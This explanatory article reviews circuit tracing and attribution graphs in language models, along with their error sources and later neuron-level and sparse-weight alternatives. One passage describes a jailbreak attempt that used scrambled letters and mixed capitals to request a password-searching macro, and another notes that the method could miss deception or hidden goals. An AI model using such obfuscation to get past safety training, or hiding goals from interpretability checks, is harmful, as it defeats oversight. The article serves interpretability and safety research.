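# The limits of circuit tracing in language models and the problem of scaling it to long reasoning

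## How circuit tracing works and where its authors say it fails

Circuit tracing is a technique for finding which internal steps led a language model to a particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to describe what a neural network computes in terms a person can follow. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a language model until it predicts text well, but leaves no description of the strategies those numbers encode. The main product of circuit tracing is the attribution graph, a diagram for one prompt and one output token. Its nodes represent pieces of the model's internal activity, and its arrows represent the effect of one piece on another.

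The AI company Anthropic published the method in March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it mainly on a small 18-layer model. The core of the graph computation comes from earlier work by Dunefsky and colleagues. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

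Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Haiku gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. A person would answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same internally, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training. Both would produce "Austin", so telling them apart requires looking inside the model.

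### Inside a transformer

Language models of this kind, called transformers, take in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and produce new text one token at a time. The model first turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, called its embedding. Each list then passes through a stack of layers that add to it in turn. Researchers call the running total at each token position the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this stream, so whatever an early layer adds stays available to later ones unless something cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities.

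A layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention carries information from one token position to another. In the Dallas prompt, the model has to produce the answer at the last word, "is", and information about "Dallas" can only get there through attention. The MLP works within a single position. It consists of many neurons, each of which responds to a pattern in the residual stream and adds its own contribution back.

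Neurons, the most obvious units to trace, are typically polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. A wiring diagram of neurons would therefore be accurate but very hard to read.

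### Features in place of neurons

Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to replace the MLPs with units that are easier to interpret. A transcoder learns to reproduce the output of an MLP layer while using only a few of its own units, called features, at a time. Each feature is active on few inputs and often stands for a recognisable concept, such as a word, a place, or a kind of token to output next.

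The version in the two papers is a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Each of its features takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Write $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The activities of the features at that layer are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

where the encoder matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ holds, for each feature, the pattern to which it responds, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from the features of that layer and every earlier one:

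$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here the decoder matrix $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds what each feature of layer $\ell'$ adds at layer $\ell$. The CLT is trained to minimise the squared difference between this estimate and the true MLP output, plus a penalty for having many active features. The penalty passes each feature's activity through a function that levels off, so it rises little when an already strongly active feature becomes stronger and depends mostly on how many features are active.

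The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token. Ameisen and colleagues chose the cross-layer design because it greatly simplifies the resulting circuits. Training a CLT takes a lot of computation up front, but the same CLT can then be used for every prompt. They note that the rest of the procedure still gives useful results with an ordinary transcoder for each layer, or even with raw neurons.

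Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the passages of text where it is most active and the output tokens it promotes most strongly. Features in early layers tend to be easy to interpret, since many respond to one word and its variants. Features in late layers are often easy too, because they push the model towards particular tokens. The abstract features in the middle layers take more work. The team sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human labels more reliable.

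### The local replacement model

The replacement model is the original model with its MLPs replaced by the features of a trained CLT. For the small 18-layer model, the replacement model built from the largest CLT gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because the researchers kept only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement model that changes the answer on half the prompts is a poor guide to how the original reached it, and small errors in one layer grow as later layers build on them.

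For each prompt they study, the researchers build a local replacement model, which is valid only for that prompt. They run the original model once on the prompt and fix the replacement model's attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each position draws on each earlier one, at the values recorded in that run. They also fix the denominators of the normalisation steps, which rescale the residual stream on its way into a layer. Finally, at every layer and token position, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's estimate of it.

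The last correction forces the local replacement model's outputs to match the original model's exactly on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near one point, where the approximation is exact at that point but gets worse further away. The exact match on the prompt is therefore not evidence that the local replacement model works by the same steps as the original.

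Fixing the attention patterns and denominators also removes the non-linear operations between one feature and the next, leaving only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. This makes it possible to calculate exactly how much of a feature's input came from each source.

### Computing the edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of node. Output nodes represent the candidate next tokens, enough to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten (usually fewer than three). Feature nodes, in the middle of the graph, represent the features active at each token position. Embedding nodes represent the prompt's tokens, and error nodes represent the part of each MLP output that the CLT failed to reproduce. Embedding and error nodes feed into the graph but have no inputs.

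An edge runs from a source $s$ to a target $t$, and its strength is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

The factor $a_s$ is the activity of the source on this prompt. The factor $w_{s \to t}$ is an effective weight: how much the input of the target would change if the source became one unit more active. Nobody can look up this weight in the original model, because it isn't stored anywhere. The researchers compute it by adding up every linear route from source to target:

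$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell})^{T}\, J_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

The sum runs from the source's layer, $\ell_s$, to the layer just below the target's layer, $\ell_t$. In each term, the decoder vector on the left is what the source adds to the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and the encoder vector on the right is the pattern the target responds to. The matrix $J$ between them describes how a change at the source's token position $c_s$ affects the target's position $c_t$. It includes paths straight up the residual stream and paths between positions through the fixed attention, but excludes any path through an MLP.

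As an example with invented numbers, suppose a feature for Dallas has an activity of 3 and its effective weight on a feature for Texas is 0.4. The edge between them is then 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. If all the other edges into the Texas feature add up to 0.5, its total input is 1.7, and the feature is active if 1.7 exceeds its threshold. In general, a feature's input equals the sum of its incoming edges, including those from error nodes, which cover whatever the features can't.

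Each edge in the graph represents only a direct effect. If Dallas features raise Texas features, and those raise the output "Austin", the influence appears as a path of two edges. A separate edge from Dallas to Austin would represent an effect that doesn't pass through any other feature. Researchers can therefore use the graph to distinguish two-step reasoning from a memorised answer. The graph omits any effect a feature has by changing attention patterns, because researchers fix those patterns in advance.

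### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output, whether directly or through other nodes. At the default settings, it cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues built an interactive viewer for tracing paths through graphs of this size. They released its code, along with details of the pruning and guidance on training a CLT, so that others could repeat the work on their own models. Lindsey and colleagues found the raw graph data "not particularly useful on its own" and counted the interface among their most important contributions.

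The researchers make the last simplification by hand, grouping related features into supernodes. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, no single feature means "Texas". Several features each represent something more specific about Texas, such as law and government in the state. The differences between them don't matter on this prompt, so the researchers group them into one supernode labeled "Texas". Another supernode, "capital", combines four features that respond most strongly to the exact word with others for the general idea, including one that is active on words for "capital" in Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian. A third, "say Austin", contains a feature that is active on landmarks in central Texas, included because it promotes the token "Austin" on this prompt.

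Grouping features takes judgement, so two careful people could draw the same graph somewhat differently. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, for instance by clustering features with similar connections, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. They did fix their labels and groups before running the experiments that test them.

### The Dallas graph and its test

The simplified graph for the prompt has two paths that meet near the top. In one, features for "Dallas", with some help from features for the word "state", activate the Texas supernode. In the other, features for "capital" activate the "say a capital" supernode, which pushes the model towards naming a capital. The two supernodes together raise the probability of "Austin", partly directly and partly through the "say Austin" features.

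There is also a shortcut, an edge that runs directly from Dallas to "say Austin" and skips Texas. The model therefore reasons in two steps and relies on a memorised association at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues report finding parallel mechanisms like this in almost every prompt they studied. A researcher who looked only for the two-step route would have found it and might well have missed the shortcut.

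All of this describes the local replacement model. To test whether it also holds for Haiku, the researchers change the activity of a group of features, insert the result into Haiku's own computation, and observe the effect on other features and on the output. For the Dallas prompt, they set each supernode in turn to a negative multiple of its normal value, and each result fit the arrows in the graph. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened Texas and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model's output shifted to other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left Texas largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" produced continuations that weren't capitals.

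A more demanding test replaces the intermediate step. The researchers ran a matching prompt about the state containing Oakland and found California features in the position the Texas features had held. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Although the prompt still contained the word "Dallas", Haiku gave "Sacramento" a probability of 97%.

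They repeated the swap with features from four other prompts:

| Features put in place of Texas | New top output | Probability | Strength of the added features |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Sacramento | 97% | 2× |
| Georgia | Atlanta | 78% | 2× |
| British Columbia | Victoria | 92% | 8× |
| China | Beijing | 66% | 8× |
| Byzantine Empire | Constantinople | 93% | 8× |

Features for places that aren't US states had to be injected much more strongly to change the model's answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into the circuit active on this prompt.

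This is good evidence that the model uses something like "which state" as a step between the question and the answer. It is weaker evidence about how much each of the two routes contributes. The researchers set the Texas features to minus two times their normal value rather than just removing them, and this works actively against Austin. The swap therefore doesn't show how well the shortcut from Dallas would have done on its own.

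In such experiments, the experimenter also has to choose a range of layers in which to apply the change, because a CLT feature contributes to many layers. Within that range, the method holds everything at its edited value and prevents knock-on effects. Effects on other features there automatically agree with the graph's direct edges, so their agreement does not test the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's final output, such as the Sacramento result of 97%, where agreement is not guaranteed.

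### How often it works and how long it takes

The Dallas example is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the figure rough and hard to make precise, and it depends on their own judgement of what was satisfying, so it isn't a measured success rate. But it is still the most informative number in either paper about how the method performs in ordinary use. The published case studies all come from the successful quarter. The researchers call them existence proofs and "a biased sample", and add that even in these cases they describe only a small fraction of what the model is doing.

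Circuit tracing can reveal mechanisms that nobody was looking for, which is the best argument for a method that doesn't need a starting hypothesis. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, the team expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. Instead, the graph led back to the line break before the second line, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active as candidate endings. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". But the same study shows how little one can conclude when a graph shows no sign of planning. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or it may have planned words for which the CLT had no features, and the graph would look the same either way.

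That ambiguity matters most to people who want to use circuit tracing to check a model for deception or hidden goals. Lindsey and colleagues write that there is a very significant chance the present method would miss the computation that matters for safety, and that finding nothing should therefore provide very little reassurance.

The other constraint is labour. When the method works, an experienced researcher can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting the experiments that check it. In its summary of the papers for general readers, Anthropic said the work takes a few hours of human effort for prompts of only tens of words. It added that the written reasoning of modern models runs to thousands of words, and that analysing it would require improving both the method and how people make sense of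 its results, perhaps with help from AI.

Each graph explains a single output token. One graph is enough for the Dallas prompt because the whole answer is one token. A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, might run to 2,000 tokens, and each token needs its own graph.

### Where the authors say it fails

Lindsey and colleagues list six situations in which their methods give no insight in practice:

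- The reasoning doesn't come down to a single crucial token. Models often reason over sentences or paragraphs, and it is frequently unclear which token one ought to trace.
- The prompt is long. The team had not scaled the method past about a hundred tokens, which is partly a matter of engineering, but longer prompts can also produce more complicated graphs.
- The internal chain of steps is long. Tracing loses some information at each step, the losses compound, and the resulting graph is harder for a person to follow.
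- The prompt involves obscure entities or obfuscated language. The CLT has probably not learned the features it would need, and error nodes take over the graph.
- The question is why the model did *not* do something, such as refuse a harmful request. By default the graphs leave out inactive features and the reasons for their inactivity.
- The output repeats a word from earlier in the text. The graph then has one edge from that word to the output and nothing more.

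Written reasoning runs into several of these limits at once. It passes a hundred tokens almost immediately, and it keeps repeating names and intermediate results from earlier lines. Circuit tracing would therefore have trouble with a chain of thought even if each graph took only a minute to read.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the six situations to a few deeper problems. The graphs don't explain how the model arrives at its attention patterns, the features leave part of its computation unexplained, and the CLT may have learned different mechanisms from the MLPs it imitates. Graphs also become hard to read as they grow. Lindsey and colleagues ask readers to imagine one of their published examples at ten times the size and without labels.

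Inactive features are a problem for circuit tracing because a circuit often works by keeping certain features off, and the graph doesn't show them. In Haiku, features for declining to answer are on by default, and features for familiar names turn them off, so the declining features are missing from the graph for a question about a famous person. The team found this mechanism by comparing two similar prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name. But the researcher has to think of a suitable pair beforehand, and much of the method's appeal was that it needed no prior guess.

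The features may also sit at the wrong level of detail. The CLT's designers have little control over how finely it divides concepts, and it often divides them more finely than researchers want, as with the feature for Texas law and government. To compensate, researchers group related features into supernodes for each prompt, which the authors describe as labour-intensive, subjective and likely to lose information.

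Researchers could avoid much of the labour of analysing each prompt separately if they could map the connections between features once, for all inputs. They might then recognise a known mechanism wherever it recurred. Part of the connection between two features runs straight up the residual stream without depending on attention, and this part is the same on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call its strength a virtual weight, and they can compute it for any pair of features.

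The obstacle is interference. Millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly all of them have some connection on paper, including pairs that are never active together and can't affect each other in practice. For a feature that promotes the names of games, the strongest virtual weights led to features for car design, oil refining and peptides. The team then weighted each connection by how often and how strongly its two features are active together. If $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over a large body of text, the corrected weight is

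$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. After this correction, the same feature's strongest connections were to features for things such as ultimate frisbee, billiards and sudoku, a clear improvement. But the correction also made some connections with tiny virtual weights appear important, which suggests it did more than remove noise. It also handled inhibition badly.

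The researchers got better results when they narrowed the subject to addition. They took the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, kept only the features active on at least ten of them, and got a global map of addition in Haiku in which most connections made sense. But addition is a very narrow and regular subject, and outside such domains Lindsey and colleagues found global circuits harder to understand than the graphs of single prompts.

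## What the extracted features leave out

An attribution graph is limited by the features of the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) it is built from. If the CLT has no feature for something the model computed, the graph has an error node with no label and no inputs. If the CLT split one concept into many narrow features, the graph contains whichever of them were active. The graph also leaves out any feature that mattered because something switched it off. The method's designers described these problems in 2025, and several groups have since tried tracing other units, including the model's own neurons.

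### Errors in the reconstruction

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on the small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest ones performed as follows:

| Model | Features in the CLT | Features active per token | Normalised reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | about 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

The error is the difference between the cross-layer transcoder's (CLT's) estimate and the true MLP output, relative to the size of that output and averaged across layers. Haiku's CLT has three times as many features and uses more than twice as many on each token, but its error is nearly twice as large.

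Bigger CLTs did better on both models, but they take more computation to train. The team estimates that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with 2 billion parameters, would take about 210 hours on one H100, a processor common in AI data centres. A CLT with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,840 hours. The second CLT would take about 18 times the computation for a model four and a half times the size, partly because the estimate allows for three times as much training text.

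The CLT with an error of 11.5% produced a replacement model that matched the original model's top token on only half the test prompts. The test left out prompts the model found easy, which probably lowered the match rate, so the rate isn't an estimate for ordinary text. This CLT also has about half the error of Haiku's.

To see how much of a single graph the errors account for, the team uses two scores. Both start from the graph's edges, with the signs removed and the values rescaled so that the inputs of each node add up to 1. Let $A_{ij}$ be the share of node $i$'s input that comes from node $j$. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the matrix

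$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

adds up the paths of every length between each pair of nodes. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the output's row of $B$, averaged by probability if there are several candidate tokens.

The completeness score is the share of node inputs that come from features or prompt tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight on the nodes that influence the output most. The replacement score is stricter, because it applies to whole paths. If $I_{tokens}$ is the total influence of the prompt's tokens on the output and $I_{errors}$ that of the error nodes, then

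$$\text{replacement score} = \frac{I_{tokens}}{I_{tokens} + I_{errors}}$$

Suppose every node in a graph gets 80% of its input from features or tokens and 20% from error nodes. Completeness is then 0.80 whatever the shape of the graph. But if every path back to the prompt has two links, the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and with four links it is 0.41.

Ameisen and colleagues compare two graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". One graph uses a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), and the other uses per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features. Completeness is almost the same, at 0.80 for the CLT graph and 0.78 for the per-layer graph, but the replacement score falls from 0.61 to 0.37.

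Path length probably explains most of the gap. Models often strengthen the same concept over several layers, which takes a chain of per-layer features to represent but only one CLT feature. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 links with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If the errors were spread evenly, those lengths would give replacement scores of about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the measured scores. This is only a rough check, because the lengths come from one prompt and the scores from another.

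Pruning loses more, because the scores count a removed node as an error. For a prompt that asks the model to finish the acronym of an invented security group, the team reports these figures:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

On some prompts, error nodes dominate the graph. The team's example is an attempted jailbreak, a prompt meant to get past a model's safety training. It asked for an office macro that would search for passwords, with many letters scrambled and the capitals mixed up. The model refused, and the graph showed active features related to refusal at the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. But almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

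The graph therefore doesn't show what triggered the refusal. The model may have deciphered the request and recognised it as malware, or it may have reacted to the scrambling itself. The difference matters for safety because a refusal that depends on odd spelling offers no protection against the same request disguised another way.

Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind later repeated the work on open models. In their joint 2025 report, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared many kinds of transcoder on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Cross-layer transcoders generally got higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, even with the same number of parameters, though the difference wasn't dramatic.

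Two attempts to make transcoders more accurate did little for the graphs. The first added a skip connection, a linear path from a transcoder's input to its output. On GPT-2, this brought the estimates closer to the true MLP outputs but generally didn't raise the replacement score, probably because the connection also carries forward errors from earlier layers, which don't count toward the score.

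They then trained one set of transcoders further so that the whole replacement model's predictions would match the original's. The mismatch, measured as KL divergence, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. So a replacement model can get better at predicting the original's output while its graphs explain slightly less.

The replication also let outsiders make their own graphs. An open library, Circuit Tracer, supports Gemma 2 2B, a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and Qwen3-4B. By the time of the report, users had generated over 7,000 graphs on the public site Neuronpedia. Gemma's graph for a version of the Dallas question has the same two-step route and shortcut as Haiku's.

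These are small models, though, and Lindsey and colleagues admit in the replication that the behaviours found in them are often less exciting than Haiku's. Training new transcoders also remains demanding. Storing the small Llama model's internal activity for a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes, and a CLT's decoder weights grow with the square of the number of layers. Lindsey and colleagues also report that in many cases error nodes were "simply too prevalent" to trace the important circuits.

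### Features that are too narrow

A feature can have a clear meaning and still be the wrong unit of analysis. Ameisen and colleagues came up with twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". They looked for a general feature for saying "during", which would be active on all twelve, but each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts.

This is feature splitting, in which a dictionary (the set of features a transcoder learns) contains many specific features where a person would expect one general one. Each of the "during" features may well stand for something sensible, such as one kind of sentence that uses the word. But anyone studying how Haiku chooses the word has to find them all, and a different subset appears on every prompt, so the mechanism can look different even if the model does the same thing each time.

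Larger dictionaries make feature splitting worse. In the "during" test, the features became less general as the CLT grew. The likely cause is the training penalty on active features. When the CLT has plenty of features, activating one for a specific combination incurs a smaller penalty than activating several general ones together. A smaller CLT would have broader features, but it would also capture less of the computation and so have more error.

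Splitting can also cause the remaining general features to miss cases they should cover. Suppose a CLT has one feature for U.S. cities and others for New York and Los Angeles. In a sentence about New York, the New York feature can already represent that it is a U.S. city, so training tends not to keep the general feature active as well. The general feature ends up covering U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles, which researchers call feature absorption. A person reading a graph about New York might see no "U.S. city" node and conclude that the model didn't use that fact, even though the New York feature already includes it.

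Narrow features are also easy to mislabel. Addition is a rare subject where researchers can check a label completely, by running every sum of two numbers up to 99 and recording when the feature is active. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes when they labelled addition features from ordinary examples of text. They thought one feature stood for sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect the problem to be much worse for subjects like refusal, where there may be dozens of fine gradations and no complete set of cases to check. A wrong label would not lower either score, because both treat every feature as explained.

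Extracted features sometimes miss structure larger than any one concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition contain lookup features for particular combinations of inputs, such as the one for 6 and 9, but don't recover this structure. In the replication, Lindsey and colleagues write that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because training encourages them to preserve information but not its geometry. A graph might therefore describe each sum reasonably well without showing the general method.

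It also isn't always clear whether the splitting is in the model or in the transcoder. When models look for a rhyme with "bent", the same researchers find features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", along with some for the actual rhyme. They say they can't yet tell whether the model combines several loose rules or the transcoder has split a single one.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the remedy is a hierarchical dictionary with both broad and narrow features. The best-known design is the Matryoshka dictionary, named after the Russian nesting dolls. Training requires a small group of features to reproduce the model's activity on its own, then a larger group that contains the first, and so on. This encourages the features in the first group to stay general.

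Researchers developed the design for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are related to transcoders but break down a model's activity at one point instead of imitating an MLP. The replication lists the design's use in transcoders as an open question and reports no measured gain from it. For now, researchers group split features by hand, although programs have begun to do some of that work.

### Features that stay silent

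An edge's strength is its source's activity multiplied by a weight, so an inactive source contributes nothing. A feature whose input is even slightly below its threshold gets no node.

Haiku has "can't answer" features that lead it to decline questions, and features for known names turn them off. Suppose one "can't answer" feature has a default input of 2 and a threshold of 0. With an unknown name, nothing reduces that input, so the feature is active and the model declines. With Michael Jordan, the known-name features add −3, which brings the total to −1 and turns the feature off. The model answers because of that −3. But the graph for the Jordan prompt shows only what led to "basketball", so it omits both the inactive feature and the −3.

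Hallucinations are also hard to explain with a graph that includes only active features. When a model makes up a fact about someone, we often need to know why its "can't answer" features didn't activate, and the graph can't show this.

To find the inactive features that matter, Ameisen and colleagues used their pairs of prompts with known and unknown names and focused on features active on at least one prompt of each pair. This reduced tens of millions of inactive features to a manageable number. For example, a feature active for the unknown "Michael Batkin" but inactive for Michael Jordan is a candidate, and the researchers can add it to the Jordan graph to see what suppressed it.

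Someone has to choose the pairs in advance, so the team has also suggested a more open-ended search that would switch off active features and look for inactive ones that then become active. They present it only as a possibility.

Virtual weights, the prompt-independent connections between features, seem to avoid these problems because they exist whether or not the features are active. If known-name features directly suppress "can't answer" features, the weight between them should be strongly negative, and researchers could find it without guessing which pair of prompts would reveal it.

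The difficulty is again interference from weights that have no effect in practice. To estimate this, Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from the 18-layer model and calculated all their connections to other features. They then searched about 150 million tokens of text to see which connected features were ever active together. Most of the smallest weights connected features that were never active together. More surprisingly, a significant proportion of the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile, did too. The team calls this suggestive but not conclusive, because they may have missed text in which some of those connections matter.

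The TWERA correction weights each connection by co-activation, so it fails to capture suppression. If one feature always silences another, the two are never active together, and the correction multiplies the weight between them by zero, however strongly negative it is.

TWERA gives a zero to two features that never activate together, whether one completely suppresses the other or their subjects are unrelated. It therefore can't distinguish the two cases, and it is most likely to delete the strongest suppressive connections. Restricting the map to one subject, as with addition, avoids this problem, but someone then has to choose the subject.

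### Tracing neurons instead

Error nodes exist because a transcoder copies the MLPs imperfectly. One way to avoid them is to trace circuits through the MLP neurons themselves, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters.

This goes against the usual view that neurons are too entangled to give small circuits. An MLP computes the activity of each neuron and then mixes all of them into the output it adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier researchers were wrong to use the coordinates of this mixed output as their baseline. When the team used the neurons' activity before the mixing, circuits became about 100 times smaller.

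They also changed how they score each neuron's contribution. The usual method, integrated gradients, took ten backward passes through the model in their setup. They used RelP instead, which takes one pass and treats the non-linear steps as fixed multipliers for a given prompt, much as the local replacement model does.

The main test is subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". For each type of sentence, the researchers selected the highest-scoring neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. They first kept the selected neurons and set the rest to their average activity, to see whether the model still chose the right verb. Then they set only the selected neurons to their average, to see whether it lost the ability. With about 200 neurons, the results were near perfect in both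 tests. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller, and using neurons required no extra training.

It is harder to say whether neurons would also match CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues reported that CLTs and per-layer transcoders both substantially outperformed neurons on all their measures. But they selected neurons by their activity, and Arora and colleagues object that the proper baseline would run the same tracing method on neurons in place of CLT features. Neither team reports that comparison on a single model, so it isn't clear how much of a CLT's advantage comes from its features and how much from how Ameisen and colleagues selected the neurons.

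The Llama team also repeated the Dallas example. They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same groups as in Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Suppressing any group except "state" changed the top answer. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

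The pairs of sentences have another advantage, because they can bring silent neurons into view. If $v(x)$ is a neuron's activity on a prompt $x$, and $x'$ is the contrasting prompt, its score is

$$\big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $m$ is the preference for one answer over the other and the derivative is how much $m$ changes with the neuron's activity. A neuron that is silent on $x$ and active on $x'$ can therefore still get a high score. Without a contrasting prompt, the formula uses $v(x)$ alone, and silent neurons drop out again.

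Neurons remain hard to interpret. The "Dallas" group includes a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un". The diagram shows 23 neurons, fewer than a tenth of those with high scores. On the agreement task, the team needed roughly 100,000 edges to preserve just over 80% of the behaviour. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

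Researchers usually label a unit by reading the text around the point where it is most active, but this may also mislead. In *ADAG*, a follow-up that automates the grouping of neurons, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at which earlier tokens drove a neuron's activity. The eight preceding tokens explained it well only in the first three layers. In later layers, the causes increasingly lay further back in the text.

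### Training models with fewer connections

Each neuron in an ordinary model connects to every coordinate of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI removed most of these connections by forcing nearly all the weights to zero while training small models on Python code. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

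Researchers tested sparse and ordinary models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One circuit needs just 12 nodes and 9 edges to determine whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. An early layer produces one signal for the presence of an opening quotation mark and another for its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to locate the mark, then copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit is small enough that the researchers could explain every step, including how the attention head locates the mark.

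The researchers understood another circuit well enough to predict its mistakes. The model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did start leaving out the second bracket on long nested lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting a new error is stronger evidence than a diagram that only fits known behaviour.

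Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues hadn't managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. They also needed about a day of work to explain each circuit by hand, even for these simple tasks.

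*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. The models are again small, and Pythia-70m, the ordinary model used as a control, has only 70 million parameters.

To learn about existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activity of each into that of the other. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, which became much more likely to output the other kind of mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. They describe these results as preliminary.

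A cheaper option is to make an existing model's weights sparse after training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix $W$ by the product of two matrices, $A$ and $B$, that consist mostly of zeros. They look for the pair that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2$$

with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries, where $h$ is the input that $W$ receives on sample text. Each column of $A$, together with the matching row of $B$, forms a unit that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. Researchers can switch these units on and off like features.

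For one MLP matrix in GPT-2, this method needed a few thousand tokens of sample text to get close to the original model's performance, while a transcoder needed about a million. Its circuits also had fewer units and far fewer connections than transcoder circuits that did equally well on the same tasks. Yan and colleagues found the same for a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model.

Counting connections favours their method, though, because the count includes every nonzero entry in a unit's read and write vectors. Their method is designed to keep those entries few, while nothing in a transcoder's training limits them. A unit with fewer connections to raw coordinates also isn't necessarily easier for a person to understand.

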